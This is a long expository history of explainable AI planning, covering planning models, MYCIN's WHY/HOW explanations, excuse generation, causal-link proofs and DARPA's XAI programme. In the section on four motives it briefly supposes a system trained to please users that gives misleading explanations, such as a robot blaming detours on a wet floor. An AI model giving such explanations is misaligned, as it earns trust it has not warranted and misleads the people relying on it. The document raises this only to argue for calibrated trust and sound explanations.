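# Explainable Planning as a Research Field: Origins, Motives and Development

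## What planning is and what it means to explain a plan

Explainable planning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a system that computes sequences of actions can explain those sequences to the people who use or are affected by them. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) named the field in *Explainable Planning*, but automated planning is much older. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces it to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. Planners have since spread beyond robots. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2026) lists energy grids, warehouses, air traffic control, search and rescue and healthcare among their uses.

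Automated planning is the area of AI concerned with computing a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal. A program that does this is called a planner. It works from a planning model, which explicitly describes the facts that can hold, the available actions, the starting state and the goal.

### A parcel and a locked door

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a depot to a clinic. Crossing the yard takes 7 minutes. Going through the hall would take only 4, with 2 to reach the hall and 2 from there to the clinic, but the door between the hall and the clinic is locked. The porter's desk has a key, but fetching it first would make the trip 8 minutes: 3 to the desk, 3 from the desk to the hall, and 2 to the clinic. The robot therefore crosses the yard, and a user who sees it take the longer route asks why it didn't go through the hall.

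Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write a planning model as five parts, M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is the set of facts that can be true or false. The parcel problem needs six facts, four for the robot's possible locations (depot, desk, hall and clinic), one for the robot having the key, and one for the door being unlocked. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact not in the set is false. The starting state I contains only "robot at depot", so the door is locked. The goal G is "robot at clinic". A is the set of actions, each with preconditions and effects, and C gives every action a cost.

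| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the yard to the clinic | robot at depot | robot at clinic | robot at depot | 7 |
| Go from depot to hall | robot at depot | robot in hall | robot at depot | 2 |
| Go to the porter's desk and take the key | robot at depot | robot at desk, robot has key | robot at depot | 3 |
| Go from desk to hall | robot at desk | robot in hall | robot at desk | 3 |
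| Go through the unlocked door | robot in hall, door unlocked | robot at clinic | robot in hall | 2 |
| Unlock the door and go through | robot in hall, robot has key | robot at clinic, door unlocked | robot in hall | 2 |

An action *a* can run in a state *s* only if *s* contains all the preconditions of *a*. The resulting state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), which is *s* with the facts that *a* makes false removed and the facts it makes true added. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action can run when its turn comes and the last state contains the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less.

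Under these rules, the robot has two valid plans. Crossing the yard reaches the goal in one action at a cost of 7, and the detour by the desk costs 8, so crossing the yard is optimal. The short route through the hall would cost 4, but it is not a valid plan because the robot gets only as far as the hall, where the door is locked and it has no key.

A person can solve a problem with six actions by hand, but real models are far larger. In a freight example from Aiello and Georgievski, with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, the action of loading a container onto a truck has 45 million versions. In the worst case, deciding whether a valid plan exists is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size (the class PSPACE). Planners therefore differ in what they guarantee. *From Capability Models to Automated Planning* (2026) distinguishes satisficing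 planners, which find some valid plan quickly, from optimal planners, which take longer but guarantee the best one. This difference affects explanation. A satisficing planner might have sent the robot to fetch the key, and the honest answer to "why not the yard?" would then be that the program stopped searching too soon.

### A language for models

Planners read their models in a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Ghallab, Howe and colleagues wrote its first manual, *PDDL* (1998), for a planning competition held that year, so that research groups could share problems and compare planners on equal terms. According to *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* (2011), the five planners in that competition were tested on well over 150 problems in each of its two tracks, drawn from seven domains, one of which the planners' developers had never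 seen.

A PDDL description has two parts. The domain description contains what stays the same from one task to the next, here the six actions. The problem description contains the objects, the starting state and the goal. If the porter unlocks the door, adding one fact to the problem description makes the route through the hall a valid plan of cost 4, which every optimal planner will return.

PDDL's designers meant the language to express the "physics" of a domain, that is, which actions are possible and what they do, and they left out all advice on how to search. A model can include the fact that a door needs a key, for example, but not the advice to try the hall first. This choice later proved useful for explanation. Fox and colleagues argue that it makes models more intuitive for users, because a person can read and check a model without understanding how any planner works.

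A trained neural network has no such text. Training adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the network's outputs fit the examples, and the weights are not labelled. A network steering the robot might also choose the yard, and that might be a good choice, but nobody could simply look up where the network stores the locked door. Fox and colleagues make the same point about AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, saying that it is not possible to fully understand why it selected a particular move.

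An explicit model supplies the raw material for an explanation, but if it contains 45 million loading actions, somebody still has to pick out the three or four facts that matter to the person asking. The organisers of the field's own workshop called model-based approaches "arguably better suited" to explanation, a phrase that *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) quotes with approval. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) is more careful, arguing that modern reasoning systems can hardly count as explainable just because they work with readable symbols. Fox and colleagues concede that even the results of linear programming, a well-understood method for finding the best value under constraints, remain hard to explain without an appeal to authority.

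### What the question asks for

*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) argues that people typically need an explanation when the plan a robot carries out differs from the plan they expected. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) adopts Hilton's observation that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". The alternative the questioner has in mind is called the foil.

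Chakraborti and colleagues turn this into a test. An explanation must let the questioner verify either that the foil does not solve the problem in the required way, or that it does but is no better than the chosen plan. The parcel question needs both parts of the test because "why not the hall?" does not specify which way through the hall the user means. Going straight through fails because the door is locked. Going by way of the desk to get the key works but costs 8, against 7 for the yard. A complete answer includes both facts, since a user told only about the lock could reply that the porter has a key.

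That answer draws on the planning model. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish such explanations from those that draw on the search algorithm or the plan itself, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still sorts explainable planning methods this way.

Explaining the algorithm means recounting the search. Suppose the planner always extends the unfinished route with the lowest total. From the depot it reaches the hall at 2, the desk at 3 and, through the yard, the clinic at 7. It extends the hall route and finds no action that can run. It extends the desk route and reaches the hall with the key at 6, and from there the clinic at 8. The route with the lowest total is now the one through the yard, at 7, which already ends at the goal, so the search stops. Someone debugging the planner wants this record, but it is mostly irrelevant to the user, and Fox and colleagues warn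 against presenting the algorithm's steps as an explanation. They also dismiss "because it got me closer to the goal", which is true of almost any action in any sensible plan.

Explanations from the model have the advantage that they hold no matter which algorithm found the plan, and Chakraborti and colleagues place most work in the field in this category. Explanations from the plan describe the sequence itself, for instance by summarising it or giving the purpose of each step. A plan of one action leaves little to describe. In the plan that fetches the key, one could explain that the trip to the desk is included because the last action requires the key. In a plan of two hundred steps, a reader may only be able to follow the plan through such links.

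### Who is asking

The same survey names three audiences. The end user works with the system or has a stake in what it does. The model designer (the survey's term is "domain designer") writes the planning model. The algorithm designer builds the planner. Chakraborti and colleagues stress the distinction between the two designers because in most real applications they are different people and may share no expertise. They reserve explanations of the algorithm for the algorithm designer and direct explanations based on the model to the end user and the model designer.

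An error in the model shows how much the audience for an explanation matters. If the caretaker now unlocks the door every morning but nobody has told the model designer, the explanation "The door is locked" describes the model accurately but is false of the building. A user standing beside the open door can see the error but cannot fix it. The model designer can, if the explanation leads back to the missing fact. The algorithm designer has nothing to fix because the planner worked correctly.

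"End user" is a broad label, though. It covers both the dispatcher who works with the planner all day and the patient who waits for the parcel and has never heard of the planner. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), on explainable AI in general, separates developers, who need technically faithful detail, from people who need an explanation they can use to seek recourse. Čyras and colleagues go further and define explanation by what the person will do with it. That seems the better guide, because a dispatcher who wants to learn the building's quirks and one who wants to lodge a complaint need different answers, even though the survey's scheme puts them in the same audience.

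### Four motives that come apart

Fox and colleagues justified explainable AI by the need for trust, interaction and transparency. They do not list reliability, and they only imply accountability, by mentioning the legal consequences of wrong decisions under transparency. Much of the literature uses these terms interchangeably, although they mean different things.

A system is reliable if it does its job consistently. Trust is an attitude people hold, which Sreedharan and colleagues describe as a willingness to put oneself in a position of vulnerability. A system is transparent to the extent that someone can inspect how it reached its decision. Fox and colleagues call planners transparent with the qualification that at least the programmers understand the process, so a claim of transparency should specify who can understand the system. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person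 or body to justify a decision to others and to bear the consequences.

A robot that always takes the best valid route is reliable, but the staff don't trust it if they think it stupid for avoiding the hall and carry the parcels themselves. Sreedharan and colleagues worry more about the reverse case, in which people trust a system more than its reliability warrants. People can be satisfied with a misleading explanation that matches what they want to hear, and a system trained to please its users would learn to produce such explanations. A robot that blamed every detour on a wet floor might gain the staff's trust without delivering parcels any faster. The aim should therefore be calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability.

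Transparency does not guarantee reliability either. Even if anyone can read the planning model, the robot will still cross the yard every day past an open door. Nor does transparency bring accountability, since a mistake the whole building can see will remain if nobody has the job of correcting it. Accountability can also exist without transparency, as when a hospital answers for late deliveries and pays for them while the supplier keeps the planner closed to everyone.

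Some explanations serve these ends better than others. Sreedharan and colleagues require an explanation to be sound, meaning that the decision should change if the reason given no longer holds. The locked door is a sound explanation because the planner would switch to the hall if the door were unlocked. The wet floor is not, because the planner would choose the yard even if the floor were dry. Sreedharan and colleagues also observe that people who come to trust a system through its behaviour ask for fewer explanations. A user who asks for few explanations may therefore be well informed or may have stopped checking.

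### How a research field meets

Conference programmes record part of the history of explainable planning. Computer scientists publish much of their research in conference proceedings, where researchers in other fields would use journals. They submit full papers, and referees choose which to accept. The main conference for planning is the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS).

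A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, usually lasting a day or less. Its organisers issue their own call for papers, refereeing tends to be lighter, and authors can often publish a fuller version of the work elsewhere later. This makes a workshop an easy way to find out whether a subject has a community. ICAPS has had one on explainable planning since 2018, and Chakraborti and colleagues describe similar gatherings at the large general AI conference IJCAI and at AAMAS, the conference on autonomous agents. A topic session is a slot in the main programme for accepted papers on one subject, so holding one shows that there is enough fully refereed work on the subject to fill it. Some conferences go further and give a subject a special track, as the AAAI conference has done for human-aware AI since 2018.

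Chakraborti and colleagues cite 67 works in their survey, including eight from the 2018 and 2019 editions of the ICAPS workshop. Workshop papers are good evidence of researchers' interests but weaker evidence that a method worked.

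## 1970s to 2015: Explaining plans before the field had a name

Researchers were writing programs that could explain their conclusions 45 years before ICAPS held its first workshop on explainable planning. The best known was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to identify the bacteria causing an infection and recommend drugs. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists. One of its rules was that if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is strong evidence, rated 0.8 on a scale up to 1, that it is *Neisseria*.

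To identify an organism, MYCIN worked backwards from the rules that conclude something about identity. It tried to confirm their premises, either with further rules or by asking the physician, so each question arose from a rule it was trying to apply. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, traces the explanation facility to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP code, and the group realised that the same rule in English would show a physician why the question mattered. In 1973 the facility did only this. Over the next two years Randall Davis turned it into two commands, WHY and HOW.

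*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the physician uses both the WHY and HOW commands. When MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the physician types WHY. The program displays its current goal, finding the category of the organism, and the rule that connects the question with that goal. It lists the premises it has already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. The remaining premise is that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If that is true, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one level and displays the rule that uses the category to determine the organism's identity. HOW moves down,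 to the basis for a premise. When the physician types HOW about the organism's tolerance of oxygen, MYCIN displays the rule it used. For the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

### What a trace of rules leaves out

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes an attempt to reuse these explanations for teaching. His program GUIDON was meant to take medical students through MYCIN's rules, and he was surprised at how little the explanation facility could help them. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the rule contains only the age and the prohibition. That might be enough to remind an experienced physician, but a student could only memorise the rule and could not judge when an exception might be worth making.

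The order of the questions was just as hard to justify. MYCIN tried rules in the order in which people had entered them, so the only true answer to "why this question before that one?" was often a rule number. Elsewhere, the person who wrote a rule had chosen the order deliberately, for instance to establish that the patient had meningitis before considering whether it was bacterial, but had not recorded the reason. Better record-keeping would still have left some gaps, because Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct.

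The MYCIN group found further faults when it reviewed the program's poor answers in 1979 and 1980. The program did not keep track of the conversation, and a simple question could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew. WHY always meant roughly "what do you need this for?", whatever alternative the physician had in mind.

A planning model fills part of this gap, because its preconditions and effects record what each step is for. It can still leave out deeper reasons. The parcel model, for example, doesn't include the reason crossing the yard takes 7 minutes.

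The retrospective gives five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. It also argues that physicians have to understand a recommendation before acting on it because they are morally and legally responsible for what they do. In a survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. This is evidence that physicians wanted explanations, but not that explanations improved their decisions. Despite this demand, Darlington (2008) found that work on healthcare expert systems had largely ignored explanation since MYCIN.

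### Simulated soldiers

The phrase "explainable AI" was in print by 2004, when van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso used it, along with the abbreviation XAI, to describe soldiers in a training game. Their paper, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, does not claim to have coined it. The game, Full Spectrum Command, trained US Army captains to lead an infantry company. The player gave orders to platoons, and the program broke each order into smaller tasks. To clear a building, for example, one squad secured the perimeter while others prepared to assault it floor by floor and room by room. With so many steps, a player could lose track of how a soldier's movements related to the original order, or blame the program for a defeat.

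In Full Spectrum Command's review after a mission, the player could replay the action, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the platoon's task, progress, organisation, numbers and ammunition. The program answered by filling in sentence templates from a log of the mission. Like a planner, it had to explain a course of action, whereas MYCIN had explained a diagnosis, which is a kind of classification.

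None of the five questions was a "why" question. The program could report that a platoon had to secure the perimeter before the assault, but not the reason, because people had written the order of the tasks by hand. Clancey had found the same fault in MYCIN's rules. Van Lent and colleagues proposed to fix it with automated planning, because a program that worked out the tasks from basic principles could retrace the reasons.

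They also report that early versions answered questions about squads and smaller teams as well as platoons. The developers removed the answers about these smaller units, partly to keep the player's attention on the platoons and partly because the explanations exposed behaviour that did not follow Army doctrine. For an evaluation in 2003, the Army asked soldiers about the game's realism and training value, but the results did not explicitly mention the explanation facility.

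### Policies and sufficient reasons

Planning researchers came to explanation from several directions, including planning under uncertainty. In a Markov decision process, an action can have several outcomes, each with a known probability, and some states bring rewards. The solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. The reason for an action therefore depends on many possible futures, which makes it hard to put into words. Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008) worked on this problem in *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* for power-plant operators, who have to take in a lot of information in an emergency.

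In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2009), Khan, Poupart and Black looked for an explanation method that would work in any domain. Their program fills in ready-made sentences about how often an action is likely to lead to states with a high reward. It then picks the smallest set that fully justifies the action.

Suppose a student's best course has an expected value of 10, with 8 coming from finishing the degree on time and 2 from good grades, and no other course is worth more than 7. If none of the values can be negative, the sentence about finishing on time is sufficient by itself, because 8 already exceeds 7. This method therefore has a criterion for when to stop explaining, unlike MYCIN, which displayed the whole rule every time.

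Khan and colleagues applied the method to advising undergraduates on their courses and helping people with dementia wash their hands. They also ran a study of the course advice with students, an early test of such explanations on their intended users.

### Excuses

In *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (2010), Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues started from a household robot whose camera sometimes failed to detect an object on a table. If the user's order involved that object, the planner found no plan. They wanted the robot to tell the user what was wrong, and they knew of no earlier work in planning on explaining why a goal cannot be reached. They defined an excuse as a change to the starting facts that would make the problem solvable. An excuse may add objects but not delete any, and it may not alter facts that could bring about the goal directly, so if the goal is for the robot to be at the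 clinic, "if the robot were already at the clinic" does not count.

Suppose the yard is shut and the key is lost. The parcel model now needs two more facts, both false: "yard open", a precondition of crossing the yard, and "key at desk", a precondition of taking the key. Suppose also that the robot can always go back the way it came. It can reach the hall and return, but it cannot reach the clinic. Any one of four changes would give it a plan.

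| Change to the starting facts | Plan | Cost of the plan | Could the robot make this fact true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The yard is open | Cross the yard | 7 | No |
| The key is at the desk | Fetch the key, go to the hall, unlock the door | 8 | No |
| The robot has the key | Go to the hall, unlock the door | 4 | Yes, if the key were at the desk |
| The door is unlocked | Go to the hall, go through the door | 4 | Yes, if it had the key |

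All four are "acceptable" excuses, meaning that no smaller part of the change would be enough. Opening the yard and unlocking the door together would not be acceptable, since either is enough alone. But the locked door is a poor excuse, because the robot could unlock it if the key were in its place. Göbelbecker and colleagues therefore call an excuse "good" if no better one explains it in this way. That leaves the shut yard and the missing key, neither of which the robot can change. A "perfect" excuse is the good excuse with the lowest cost, and whoever sets up the system decides what each kind of change costs. If reopening the yard costs more than finding the key, the key is the perfect excuse.

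Göbelbecker and colleagues find excuses with an ordinary planner. They give it extra actions that change a starting fact and can run only before the first normal action. Each extra action adds so much to a plan's total that a shorter plan can never make up for an unnecessary change. If every change adds 100, the four totals in the parcel problem are 107, 108, 104 and 104. The planner returns an excuse with a total of 104, either the robot having the key or the door being unlocked. The robot could bring about either fact under other circumstances, so the program makes the conditions for doing so its new goal and searches again. The search ends at the missing key, which no action can put back. The program never reports the shut yard, although it is an equally good excuse.

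The search for an explanation is sometimes circular. In one example, two keys are each locked in a room that only the other key can open. "The door is locked" and "the robot lacks the key" then explain each other, and both count as good explanations under the definition.

Göbelbecker and colleagues measured computing time and the cost of the excuses, but did not ask users whether the excuses helped. They took problems from planning competitions and deleted facts or objects until no plan remained. A satisficing planner found excuses for most of these problems in a few seconds, while an optimal planner often ran out of time. On one logistics problem, the satisficing planner took about a second to find an excuse of cost 5.5, and the optimal one took 29 minutes to find one of cost 4.5.

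The method also cannot supply a missing action. If the model designer forgot to let the robot unlock doors, changing the starting facts will not reveal the omission. Göbelbecker and colleagues conceded that a new action may sometimes be the better explanation, but there were far too many possible actions to search. Fu, Tian and colleagues soon objected that a planner that only reports failure gives people no clues, and proposed "virtual actions" that complete the plan and hint at what the model lacks.

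In *Preferred Explanations* (2011), Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith used planning to generate explanations of observed behaviour, and preferences to choose among those explanations. They did not set out to explain the planner's own plans.

### The chain behind an action

Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, wrote about people who carry out a plan themselves, such as firefighters or elderly people with a digital assistant. These users are competent to judge the plan. If they cannot see the reasons for it, they may mistrust the system and ignore it, perhaps when the situation is critical.

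Their explanations rest on causal links. A causal link (*s* →*p* *s′*) records that step *s* makes true a fact *p* that step *s′* needs. Suppose the yard is still shut but the porter has found the key. The robot's plan is to fetch the key, go from the desk to the hall, and unlock the door and go through. It has four links:

- Fetching the key makes "robot has key" true for unlocking the door.
- Fetching the key makes "robot at desk" true for going to the hall.
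- Going to the hall makes "robot in hall" true for unlocking the door.
- Unlocking the door and going through makes "robot at clinic" true, which is the goal.

Two rules turn the links into a proof. With CR(*s*, *p*, *s′*) for a causal link and Nec(*s*) for "step *s* is necessary", they are:

CR(*s*, *g*, goal) ⇒ Nec(*s*)

CR(*s*, *p*, *s′*) and Nec(*s′*) ⇒ Nec(*s*)

A step is necessary if it achieves a goal *g*, or if it makes true a fact that another necessary step needs. To answer "why fetch the key?", the program first proves that unlocking the door is necessary, because it gets the robot to the clinic. Fetching the key is then necessary because unlocking the door requires it. In words, the explanation is "The robot fetches the key to unlock the door, and it goes through the door to reach the clinic."

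The links also allow a second proof, in which the robot goes to the desk so that it can walk from there to the hall, and walks to the hall so that it can go through the door. This proof is valid but useless as an explanation. Larger plans have many more such proofs. For a plan with 26 actions, grouped under 21 broader tasks, Seegebarth and colleagues let their program search for up to two seconds per step. It found between 1 and 8,147 explanations for each step, and 961 on average. They left the harder problem of choosing the explanation a person would want to future studies with users.

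The broader tasks help keep an answer short. In the example of sending a photo by phone, the user opens the album in order to select a picture, and selects it in order to press "send by e-mail". The explanation can stop there because pressing "send by e-mail" is part of sending the picture, a task in the original problem. The program can also explain why one step must come before another.

A step is "necessary" here only in the sense that it cannot be removed from this particular plan. Suppose the yard is open after all and a satisficing planner still sends the robot for the key. The same proof would show that fetching the key is necessary, although crossing the yard would have been a minute faster. A causal chain explains what a step does within the plan but cannot justify choosing that plan over another. Seegebarth and colleagues could guarantee that their explanations were correct with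 respect to the planner, but an error in the planner's model could still make an explanation wrong.

Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation* tool builds on this work to translate the proofs into English and German. The Ulm group also built the technique into an assistant for setting up a home theatre. The assistant uses a model of the devices to compute the steps for connecting them, and the user can question whether a step is necessary.

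### Plans as drafts

These methods all begin with a fixed problem. David Smith of NASA's Ames Research Center challenged that assumption, drawing on his experience with the Mars rovers. In *Planning as an Iterative Process* (2012), he argued that better algorithms for time, resources and uncertainty would not be enough, because planning also has to fit into an iterative process that begins before anyone has settled the goals. *The Challenges of Interactive Science Planning* (2013) lists the geologists, atmospheric scientists and biologists who plan a rover's activities, together with engineers responsible for mobility, the arm, the instruments, power and temperature. Their requests can exceed what the rover has time and energy to do, which planners call oversubscription.

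If Smith is right, people need explanations while they can still change the plan. A geologist who learns that her rock was left out because the arm would use too much power can ask for a measurement that uses less, and the next plan will have a different goal. The firefighter, who has a finished plan, mainly needs an explanation to decide whether to follow it.

### Papers without a field

By 2012 researchers had several working methods for explaining plans, but they hardly formed a community. Although Seegebarth and colleagues cited both Khan and Göbelbecker, they wrote that researchers had rarely addressed how to explain plans. The papers appeared at general conferences on planning and AI, and Göbelbecker and colleagues also presented theirs at a seminar on cognitive robotics. Göbelbecker's group wanted a robot that could ask for help and models that were easier to debug, while Seegebarth's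 wanted to prevent mistrust. Accountability, which the MYCIN group had raised in connection with physicians' legal duties, played little part in this work.

"Explanation" meant something different in each paper. It could be a statement about likely rewards, a change to the starting facts, an account of past events or a proof that a step was needed. Nobody could have compared these methods on a common test, because they were designed to answer different questions. There was also no outside pressure to bring them together, of the kind that DARPA, the US defence research agency, later applied through its explainable AI programme.

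The community identified its precursors later. Smith and Susanne Biundo, one of Seegebarth's co-authors, were among the four organisers of the 2018 workshop. Its page, ICAPS's *EXplainable AI Planning* (2018), includes the papers by Smith, Seegebarth and Sohrabi in a sample of related work, but not those by Khan and Göbelbecker. The organisers invited further suggestions.

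## 2016 to 2019: Explanation becomes a public demand on AI

Work on explaining plans had lacked outside pressure until the US military provided it. On 10 August 2016 the defence research agency DARPA published *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals to build machine-learning systems whose decisions their users could understand.

DARPA's call describes the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early systems reasoned with more or less readable symbols and could print a trace of their steps. DARPA cites work on MYCIN and on van Lent's simulated soldiers among the attempts to make such systems explainable. But those systems were too expensive to build and performed badly in the real world. Machine learning did better, but its models were much harder to read. DARPA therefore confined the programme to machine learning, which supplied the "most critical and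 most opaque components" of current systems.

DARPA's intended user was someone who depends on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who needs to know why a program flagged some activity, or an operator who has to decide how to use an autonomous system on future missions. DARPA wanted these users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" such systems. "Appropriately" implies that the aim was calibrated trust rather than simply more trust. This definition of the user leaves out people who never use the system but have to live with its decisions, like the patient waiting for the parcel, and the stated goal does not include answering to them.

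A day after the call, the programme's manager told possible bidders to expect 8 to 12 development teams, each costing roughly $800,000 to $2 million per year (Gunning, 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). DARPA chose 11. If all of them stayed within that range, they cost between $8.8 million and $22 million a year, or $35 million to $88 million over the four years from May 2017. The per-team range is a planning figure from before the awards, and the totals exclude the cost of evaluation and of a separate team of psychologists.

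### Three ways to explain a learned model

DARPA assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of weights, are often the most accurate models and the least explainable. Decision trees, which reach a conclusion through a readable series of tests, are easier to explain but less accurate. Gunning and Aha illustrated this tension in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) with a graph they call "notional", so its points are not measurements.

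The programme pursued three strategies for getting more of both. "Deep explanation" changes a deep network so that parts of it correspond to things a person can name. For instance, the team at Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its program could report that an object is a bicycle because it has both. The "interpretable models" strategy is to learn a readable model from the start, such as a short list of if-then rules.

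In "model induction", researchers explain a network by experimenting on it from outside, without changing it. Suppose a trained network steers the parcel robot. A researcher could make many small changes to the building, record which route the network picks after each one, and fit a simple rule to the results, such as "it crosses the yard whenever the hall door is locked". The rule is only an approximation, and it could match every case tried without being a sound explanation. For example, if the hall lights happened to be off whenever the door was locked, the network might be reacting to the lights.

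A planner that works from a readable model does not need these techniques. But DARPA also asked each team for an explanation interface that would account for the user's task and mental model and let the user ask further questions. In designing this interface, the teams faced the same difficulty as planning researchers in selecting what a particular person needed to know.

### Eleven teams and their tests

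Five of the 11 teams worked on data analysis, such as recognising activities in video. Three worked on autonomy, such as controlling a simulated drone, and three worked on both. Another team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. Clancey, from the MYCIN project, co-wrote one of the essays describing that team's methods.

Gunning and Aha argue that no automatic test can show whether an explanation works, because that depends on how much it helps people. The plan was therefore to have users perform a task under four conditions: with the system's explanations, with only partial explanations, with no explanations, and with a state-of-the-art system that offers none. Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates their effect. Comparing it with the state-of-the-art system shows whether making the model explainable reduced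 its performance.

The evaluators wanted to know whether users were satisfied, could predict the system's behaviour in new situations, did the task better, and knew when not to rely on the system. Each question needs its own measurement, since a user may like an explanation and still predict the system's behaviour wrongly.

The programme had an 18-month phase in which teams worked on problems of their own choosing, followed by 30 months of government evaluations. The teams demonstrated early versions in May 2018 and began formal evaluations that autumn. Gunning and Aha report modest results. In initial studies, SRI International's team found that explanations substantially improved users' performance. Researchers at Rutgers University found that showing people a few well-chosen training examples made their reasoning about a model more accurate. Gunning and Aha give no figures for either result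 and conclude only that the three strategies "merit further investigation". Gunning managed the programme and Aha led its evaluation, so they were also judging their own work.

DARPA scheduled the programme to run to 2021. According to its programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the final product was to be a library of software modules that defence and commercial developers could build on.

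### "XML rather than XAI"

David Aha, of the Naval Research Laboratory, also worked on planning. He co-wrote two papers at the 2018 workshop on explainable planning and was its invited speaker. In the abstract of his talk, which ICAPS published on the workshop's page, he wrote that all 11 DARPA projects focused on machine learning (ML) and that the programme "could have been called XML rather than XAI".

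The remark was fair, although planning did appear as an addition to systems that learned. Gunning's briefing had allowed the autonomy teams to explain "planning, decision, or control modules" as well as learned policies. The team at the University of California, Los Angeles, also used its scene representation for planning tasks.

Aha nevertheless thought the programme was useful to his audience because it was making AI researchers aware that they needed social scientists to help design and evaluate explanations. He thought planning researchers needed that help just as much.

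In *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018) observed that interest in explainable AI had grown since DARPA launched its programme, and that most of the work tried to explain or verify neural networks. They argued that planning was well placed to meet the same demand for transparency because it is based on models.

### The IJCAI workshop and its critic

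At the 2017 IJCAI workshop on explainable AI, Fox, Long and Magazzeni presented the paper that named explainable planning. That workshop was about AI in general, and ICAPS held its own a year later. IJCAI held another workshop on explainable AI in 2018. Aha, who helped to organise it, described it as not limited to machine learning.

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, and his colleagues drew on material from the 2017 workshop for the best-known criticism of explainable AI in these years. They argued that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves. Someone who builds classifiers may find a display of network activity clear and forget that an intelligence analyst has never seen one. Clancey had met a version of this problem when he tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules.

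Miller and his colleagues checked 23 papers from the workshop. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, report what they found:

| What the paper did | Papers out of 23 |
|---|---|
| Cited relevant social science | 4 |
| Built a model on that research | 1 |
| Tested its explanations empirically | 0 |

Miller's group called their survey of papers from a single workshop a "light scan". Workshop papers often describe unfinished work, so the lack of tests is weaker evidence of neglect than it would be in journal articles. The lack of social science is harder to excuse, because researchers can read about how people explain things before they build anything. Funders' priorities don't fully explain the missing tests either, since DARPA had included user tests in its programme from the beginning. Suh and colleagues later found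 a similar shortage of tests in a far larger set of papers.

Miller also wrote a long review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence: Insights from the Social Sciences*, which Gunning and Aha cite as an example of work from a cognitive psychology perspective. Its central finding is that the explanations people give each other are contrastive, selective and social.

Explanations are contrastive because they answer questions that contain a foil, as the parcel question does. They are selective because people mention only one or two of many causes. "The door is locked" is enough for most listeners, although the route also depends on how long it takes to fetch the key and where the depot is. Seegebarth and colleagues had left this kind of selection to later research.

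Explanations are social because they are part of a conversation, and a good one depends on what the listener already knows. The porter already knows about the lock, so needs to hear instead that fetching the key would take a minute longer than crossing the yard. In DARPA's programme, the Berkeley team proposed using a model of the user's beliefs to choose an explanation.

These findings describe how people explain things to one another. It would take separate experiments to show whether people make better decisions when a machine's explanations have the same properties. The findings did give planning researchers a clearer goal, and planning models are particularly well suited to contrastive questions because a program can use them to work out what would happen under the alternative.

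The criticism spread slowly. Suh and colleagues counted roughly 15 new citations of the paper with the scan in 2018–2019, compared with 100 in 2023–2024. Planning researchers heard the criticism directly at ICAPS 2022, where Miller gave an invited talk called "Beware the Inmates Running the Asylum", with "inmates" referring to AI researchers.

### How quickly the literature grew

Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers and preprints. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI published over about a decade. A paper qualified if its title or abstract contained the abbreviation "XAI", or a word beginning with "explainab", "understandab", "interpretab" or "transparen" within one word of "AI", "artificial intelligence", "ML" or "machine learning". They excluded reviews, workshop papers and work in languages other than English.

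This search includes papers that use the phrase "explainable AI" once in passing, but misses those whose abstracts mention only "interpretable neural networks" or "explainable planning". It also leaves out workshop papers, which include some of the early work on explaining plans. The total covers a whole decade, so it doesn't show when the growth began.

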